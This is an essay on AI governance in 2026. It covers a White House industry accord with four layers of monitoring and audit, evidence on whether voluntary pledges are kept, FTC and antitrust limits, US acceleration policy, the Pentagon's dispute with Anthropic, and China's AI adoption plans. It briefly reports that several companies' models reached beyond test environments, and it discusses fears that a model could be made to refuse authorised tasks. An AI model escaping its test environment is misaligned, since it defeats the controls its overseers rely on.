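The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its main author was apparently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation he had at a state dinner. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that he was sitting next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and that he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on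 29 September.

Six executives signed it that day alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges. No Chinese or European company signed either.

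Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
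2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking came soon after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

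On paper, the outside auditor and the board committee improve on the earlier pledges, but the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could set up a weak monitoring system that works as designed and receive a clean report. Financial auditors avoid this problem by comparing a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which might eventually serve the same purpose, but the signatories would write them.

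The fourth layer depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who cause him trouble, even those on a committee that is independent of the managers.

Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* observes that the Accord, as signed, lets companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and specifies no penalties. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the text, which uses "should" throughout, and argued that every signatory already had all four layers. It also argued that the Accord asked for less than the signatories had publicly demanded that month. This is clearly true of Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

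The complaint about deadlines is now out of date. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on some dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committee is looser. The White House said companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

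These dates make the pledge easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor and who it is. But there is no deadline for completing the audits, which is harder than hiring an auditor.

### Have companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) turns the eight commitments in the 2023 pledge into a detailed rubric and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

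A zero here means that the company had disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may still protect its models, since firms have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about their security. But this secrecy undermines a joint pledge much as neglect would, because Meta's promise gives Google no assurance if Google cannot tell whether Meta is protecting its weights.

The Seoul pledge has a similar record. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the weaknesses are not confined to a few companies. A gentler comparison would be hard to justify,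 since these companies say that their products could cause catastrophes. It is still a bit harsh, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, while the AI industry wrote its first framework in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that could threaten human survival. The institute campaigns for tighter rules, and its choice of questions reflects that, but the top of its ranking is similar to SaferAI's.

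Meta signed both early pledges and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither, yet all three were in the index's bottom group. One would not expect this if signing made a large difference, though so few companies prove little.

Disputes over individual cases have not been resolved. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published details of its safety testing only weeks later. *Time* magazine reported that August that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was hard to settle partly because Google had called the first release experimental, and the pledge does not specify whether it covers experimental releases.

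### What happened in the chemical industry

None of this evidence shows what the companies would have done without a pledge. To find that out, researchers need a group of similar companies that did not sign. The AI industry is too small to provide one, but the American chemical industry did.

In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

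King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. They used the toxic releases that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism, because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work and not be expelled.

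Companies with worse problems may have had more reason to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants whose owners had not joined. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. No such correction is perfect, so I would not rely on the exact figure. But two studies with different methods found no sign of the improvement that the industry had advertised.

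Both studies were possible only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI companies face no comparable requirement, so if the Accord fails in the same way, outsiders may not be able to tell. The Accord does provide for outside auditors, which the early Responsible Care programme lacked. Whether these auditors publish their findings will therefore matter more than the Accord's other three layers.

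### Broken promises and the FTC

A company can choose whether to make a public pledge, but breaking one can be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Four days after the 2023 pledge, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could enforce those commitments.

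The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. It has won such cases over privacy, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and fines can follow if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. In the pause game, the expected penalty for a first broken pledge is therefore small.

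Safety pledges are also harder to enforce than privacy promises. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not have chosen it for its biosecurity controls, and a promise to "aim to" do something is nearly impossible to break. But a company that publicly agreed to the new deadline for hiring an auditor and then hired nobody would have broken a specific promise. Because specific promises are easier to enforce, company lawyers have a good reason to prefer vague ones.

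The FTC's willingness to act is uncertain. The lawyer DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that, under the administration's AI Action Plan, the agency must review its earlier cases for anything that unduly burdens innovation. The FTC has since set aside an order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, the agency now wants concrete evidence of actual unfair or deceptive practices before it brings an AI case.

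However, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies after a series of incidents with AI agents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines, so he would be policing an agreement he helped to oversee.

### Antitrust law

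Companies could get into legal trouble for keeping a pledge to slow down AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing test methods is unlikely to cause legal problems, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because it keeps a better product from customers, as a cartel might.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous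 would be making a similar argument.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

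The subscribers will probably struggle if public statements are their main evidence, because they have to prove an agreement, and executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new laws. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case gives a cautious lawyer reason to keep executives out of meetings where someone might discuss delaying a launch.

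The Accord, signed 11 days later, mostly avoids the problem because it sets no limit on the pace of development. If the companies later used their regular meetings to agree on such a limit, Trump's signature would probably not protect them. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it.

Ferguson is unsympathetic to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

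Guidance would be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests or warn one another about incidents. It would help less with a coordinated slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still sue. For that, companies would need Congress to grant an exemption or to impose the slowdown itself, in which case they would not need an agreement.

### The case for pledges

The best argument for pledges is that they are fast. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week, while Congress has been debating AI for years. A pledge also lets companies, which know their models best, try out a safeguard before it becomes law, when a mistake would be harder to correct.

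Pledges can also become the basis for later rules. O'Brien and Miller's 2023 report described that year's commitments as a way to address risks immediately, ahead of a longer push for legislation. The Center for AI Safety supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, partly in the hope that they would lead to binding rules. To some extent they did. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that President Biden's executive order on AI built on the companies' promises. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California and the EU now legally require the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

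AI Central argues that if Congress turns the Accord into law, the six signatories will have written the law's requirements, which they already meet but smaller rivals would have to pay to meet. Legislators could exempt small developers, so the more likely danger seems to be a law that requires almost nothing new of the largest companies.

Another worry is that a pledge can take the place of a law. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act. The two White House pledges differ on this point. In 2023 the administration was seeking legislation, and the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covered the same ground. In 2026 Trump praised "tremendous self-policing"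 and had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. The Accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

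## The United States: federal policy to speed AI up

Since January 2025 the main aim of federal AI policy has been to stay ahead of China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

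### The argument for racing

Trump had made the same case more formally in the preamble to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where he called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a large military and economic advantage.
2. It also sets the standards that other countries end up following.
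3. If the United States slows down, China will take the lead and get both.

There is good evidence that AI matters for security. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. But a lead in AI makes a country safer in the long run only if the country can use it to achieve something lasting. If China could match each American model within a year, the United States would need a better model every year to keep its lead.

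The claim about standards is weaker, as the Brussels effect shows, though a more modest version is plausible. Developers who build on American chips and software will probably keep using them, which gives American firms commercial influence but doesn't determine which safety tests a model must pass.

Whether a delay would give China the lead depends on how long the delay lasts, how big the US lead is and whether China slows down too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, told the Associated Press that it "should be easy to cooperate" on a mutual slowdown. That seems optimistic, but the argument for racing relies on an unsupported assumption that such cooperation is impossible.

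A race may also create some of the danger it is supposed to prevent. Developers in a hurry are more likely to build a model they cannot control, and winning the race doesn't protect anyone from such a model. American acceleration also gives Beijing a reason to accelerate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down for a year would raise the chance of China taking the lead from 10% to 30% and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 2%. Slowing down then adds 20 percentage points to one risk and removes 3 from the other, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be about seven times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will easily accept that, but someone who thinks slowing down would not reduce the risk at all will never want to slow down, however bad the catastrophe would be. Trump appears to hold the second view, as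 he said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". His quarrel with the companies is therefore at least as much about the probability of catastrophe as about China.

Trump also said that winning would help to address the risks. This makes sense if a country with a comfortable lead gives up some of it to work on safety, but that means slowing down at some point, and he has not said when he would.

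### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, contains more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. The law firm McDermott describes the plan's goals as nonbinding in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The plan could not appropriate money or change a statute, so its effects depend on later orders and budgets. Trump signed three orders on the day the plan was published, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.

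The largest programme since then is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and AI agents into a single platform, which scientists would use to train specialised models, test hypotheses and run automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, though there is no agreed way to measure this.

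The order made the work "subject to available appropriations" and provided no new money. The department offered $293 million in March 2026, and by July federal agencies had committed over $5 billion across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

Much of this money would otherwise have gone to other research. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Trump's budget request would cut the foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Congress may reject the cut, which seems at odds with the aim of staying ahead in AI because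 the foundation funded decades of the research behind it.

Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, told Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that in January the government abruptly ended the grant programme he was relying on. He then won Genesis funding because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes, but a biologist who did not use AI would have found it harder to replace the lost funding.

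### Permits, chips and exports

The permits order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or at least $500 million of investment. It directed agencies to exempt more of them from lengthy environmental reviews and to offer federal land. The next day, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The order's reach is limited because most data centres stand on private land, where local officials control zoning and utilities control the connection to the grid.

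The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to verify where advanced chips are, but the Trump administration has also moved to allow more exports. In May 2025 it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been designing to comply with the controls.

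Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. That might be right over a decade, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument against slowing down. If a short American delay would give China the lead, selling China the main thing it lacks should worry the administration just as much.

The exports order aims to spread American AI among friendlier countries. It directed the Commerce Department to assemble packages of chips, models and applications from groups of American companies, and to help them get federal loans and guarantees. That October, Commerce asked the industry how to run the programme. The programme's success depends on foreign governments trusting American suppliers, and Washington gave them a reason for doubt in June 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar,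 2026) reports that the White House used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The concern may well have been justified, but a foreign ministry that uses an American model would notice how quickly Washington can cut off its access.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

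The government has put the most pressure on a company's own rules through procurement. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these restrictions as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

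That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

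On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the company's limits on its use. These threats make little sense together because they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

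Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic as hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

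The department had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also rejected the idea that Anthropic could sabotage military systems. Once Claude is running on those systems, Anthropic cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. It could only supply a new model, which the department would test before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

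The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the law before it did not require a bad motive.

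The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The majority has a point, because a company that cannot change a deployed model can still train the next one to refuse. But almost every software supplier decides what its product will and won't do, so this reading could make nearly all of them supply chain risks. Anthropic made that argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would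 threaten all defence contractors.

The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the department can keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The rest of the government may still use it.

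Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, and complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Lin describes.

The strongest argument for the department is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face too much uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It does not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original announcement did.

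The department may also have accepted similar limits from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI says its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", so the wording may be weaker than it sounds.

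The US government penalised Anthropic for holding back, whereas in the pause game a government could make restraint worthwhile by penalising companies that proceed. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. Any developer that sells to the government now has to consider that cost before it writes a rule that officials might dislike.

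### Testing models on $10 million a year

The federal body that sets AI standards and tests models began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 30 November that the center gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The commitments to Genesis are 500 times the center's annual budget.

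The centre's duties under the Action Plan included evaluating frontier models for national security risks and assessing Chinese models. But no federal law requires developers to submit their models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) and made participation voluntary for companies.

The $10 million understates what the government can do, because the NSA has its own experts and a far larger budget. But its experts specialise in hacking, and a model might be dangerous because it helps someone make a biological weapon or pursues goals of its own. The NSA is also unlikely to publish much, so its tests would do little to reassure the public or other governments.

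The ban on Anthropic's models that same month shows what can happen without a regular system. The White House acted quickly, but it had to use an export law because Congress has passed no law on AI safety. Officials who cannot test a model well must either trust its developer or ban the model on suspicion, and the administration has done both.

### Dependence on the companies

The government relies on the same companies that it promotes. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department gave itself 180 days from early March to remove the company's products, and in September it was still moving classified work to other suppliers, aiming to finish by October. That is fairly quick for military software, but the department spent half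 a year relying on a supplier it had called an unacceptable threat.

Money also flows from industry to government programs. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years for scientific research, including the Genesis Mission and the national laboratories. Lilly (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that this will get the next generation of American scientists used to Nvidia's hardware and software. Nvidia also depends on the administration for permission to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed AI risks as overblown. These ties will make it awkward for the government to regulate Nvidia or look for alternatives, though they don't prove that the company bought a policy.

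Companies have also praised the AI Action Plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes statements from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies. Their approval is little evidence of whether the plan is good for anyone else.

### The votes on data centres

Data centres have become the most unpopular part of the policy. By September 2026, Americans in both parties were complaining about electricity bills, water supplies and lost farmland. Politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from the projects, but Trump continued to support them.

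On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) mentions only one victory for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

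These results probably exaggerate national opposition, because a measure gets onto the ballot only where enough people already object. Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water and air pollution, so the results were not votes for precautionary regulation of AI either. They still matter a great deal for acceleration, because faster federal permits are of little use to a developer who cannot get a town's consent, and the administration has no simple way to overrule dozens of towns.

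### Trump's refusal to slow down

By September 2026, leaders of the companies that the policy promotes were asking for a slowdown. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's call for one. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways to pace the technology.

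Trump dismissed the warnings and blamed them on unnamed "negative forces", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails". On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the danger "a hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This leaves open how the president would learn that a model was dangerous, and what would happen under his successors.

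He asked a better question about motives when he challenged his audience to say when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, who now co-chairs the White House's council of science advisers, repeated his charge of regulatory capture, which fits poorly with rules that would bankrupt the companies. Sacks also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits over cyberattacks using their products. That may be true, and it would be a reason to take the danger more seriously, since a company doesn't worry about liability for harm it thinks cannot happen.

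Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were frightened, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This is partly fair, because Anthropic could have delayed its next model in September but did not announce a delay until November. However, Sacks ignores the competitive pressure and antitrust risk that led the companies to ask. His position also undercuts Trump's argument, because he wrote that he would support a voluntary slowdown by every leading American developer, which would help China as much as a compulsory one.

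House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position. He wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the United States to lose its edge, and he proposed getting industry leaders into one room. Trump brought them together at the end of the month, when six of them signed the White House Accord.

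## China: planned adoption of AI under state control

Trump's reason for not slowing AI down is China, whose government is also speeding it up. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), finds striking similarities between the two countries' plans, including the language of strategic competition. The plans differ most on the role of the state. The US government mainly removes obstacles for companies, while the Chinese government sets targets for how widely people should use AI and directs money, computing power and officials towards meeting them. It also decides which AI services may reach the Chinese public.

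### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The targets come from a programme called AI Plus. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) is meant to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

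The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, made AI Plus part of China's economic strategy until 2030. AI appears 52 times in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. The government intends to build national computing clusters, buy computing services and lower the cost of computing for small firms. Some large Chinese banks were aiming to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

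China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the country's first major national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The plan only commits the government to "explore" AGI, and the writer Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that officials have steered companies towards practical uses of today's AI. The word "explore" is thin evidence either that Beijing is racing to AGI or that Chinese companies are not.

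China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, so if all of that capacity could work on one job at full speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 13 hours. The largest Chinese models have each used only about a fifth as many operations in training, according to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The national total includes many scattered data centres that no developer can combine, so it is a poor guide to who could train a frontier model.

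Beijing also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to recognise it in academics' careers. Open-weight models suit a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users run them on their own hardware. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

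### How a target reaches a factory

The State Council's document contains few details, so ministries write plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies and cultivating two or three that are strong enough to dominate their markets. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, promotes "pilot bases" where companies can try AI on real industrial problems. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports more than 30.

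Local governments then add their own plans. Chongqing's plan emphasises robots and agents for particular industries. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a pilot base for industrial software, where it will run 20 demonstration projects for other firms to copy.

The central government leaves many details undecided. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes the five-year plan as having many aspirations but few specifics. For example, it promises companies more data from state-funded research without specifying who will decide which companies get it. The State Council also wants officials to tolerate failed trials and share investment risk, which should encourage experiments but could make bad projects harder to stop.

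### What the 80% figure counts

On 1 December 2026 Xinhua reported NDRC data showing that the penetration rate of AI in China's key industries had exceeded 80%. The report did not define penetration, list the industries or explain the method. The figure does not show that China has met its 2027 target early, because that target covers devices and agents, not industries.

Suppose there are 100 factories with 50 production steps each, and 81 of them install an AI camera to inspect finished goods. AI has penetrated 81% of the factories but less than 2% of the production steps. If the NDRC counts industries rather than factories, a few early users in each industry might be enough for a high penetration rate.

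Comments by Chinese experts suggest that much of the adoption is shallow. Zhu Keli, who heads an economic research institute, told Xinhua that many applications had remained sample projects in the previous stage. He also warned sectors such as healthcare and education against adopting AI just because it is fashionable. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said that AI is hard to deploy at scale in manufacturing because of cost, varied production conditions, and strict data and reliability requirements, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The same article reports that China has more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that use AI widely for jobs like quality inspection. Adoption is substantial, but the 80% figure is not useful for comparing China with other countries.

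The 70% and 90% targets are also easy to meet on paper. The State Council's examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, home appliances and wearables. If a phone maker adds an AI assistant to its next model, every buyer counts as an adopter, including those who never open it, so people replacing their old phones could achieve much of the target without any policy. A factory can rename its existing automation "AI". Local officials who want to please their superiors have little reason to object, and the superiors have little reason to either, since they have targets of their own. Beijing could measure defects found or hours saved, but these figures would be harder to collect and would probably look less impressive.

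### Controls on content and on loss of control

| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative services, 2023 | Binding | Political and other illegal content |
| Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 | Binding | Deception and tracing who made something |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Agents that act outside their users' control |
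| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | Catastrophic risk and political security |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already compulsory | State security and ownership of technology |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) says China uses the registration and labelling measures to reduce the risks of generated content. Under the 2023 measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". The technical requirements issued in 2024 list 31 risks to test for, starting with political ones such as inciting people to subvert state power.

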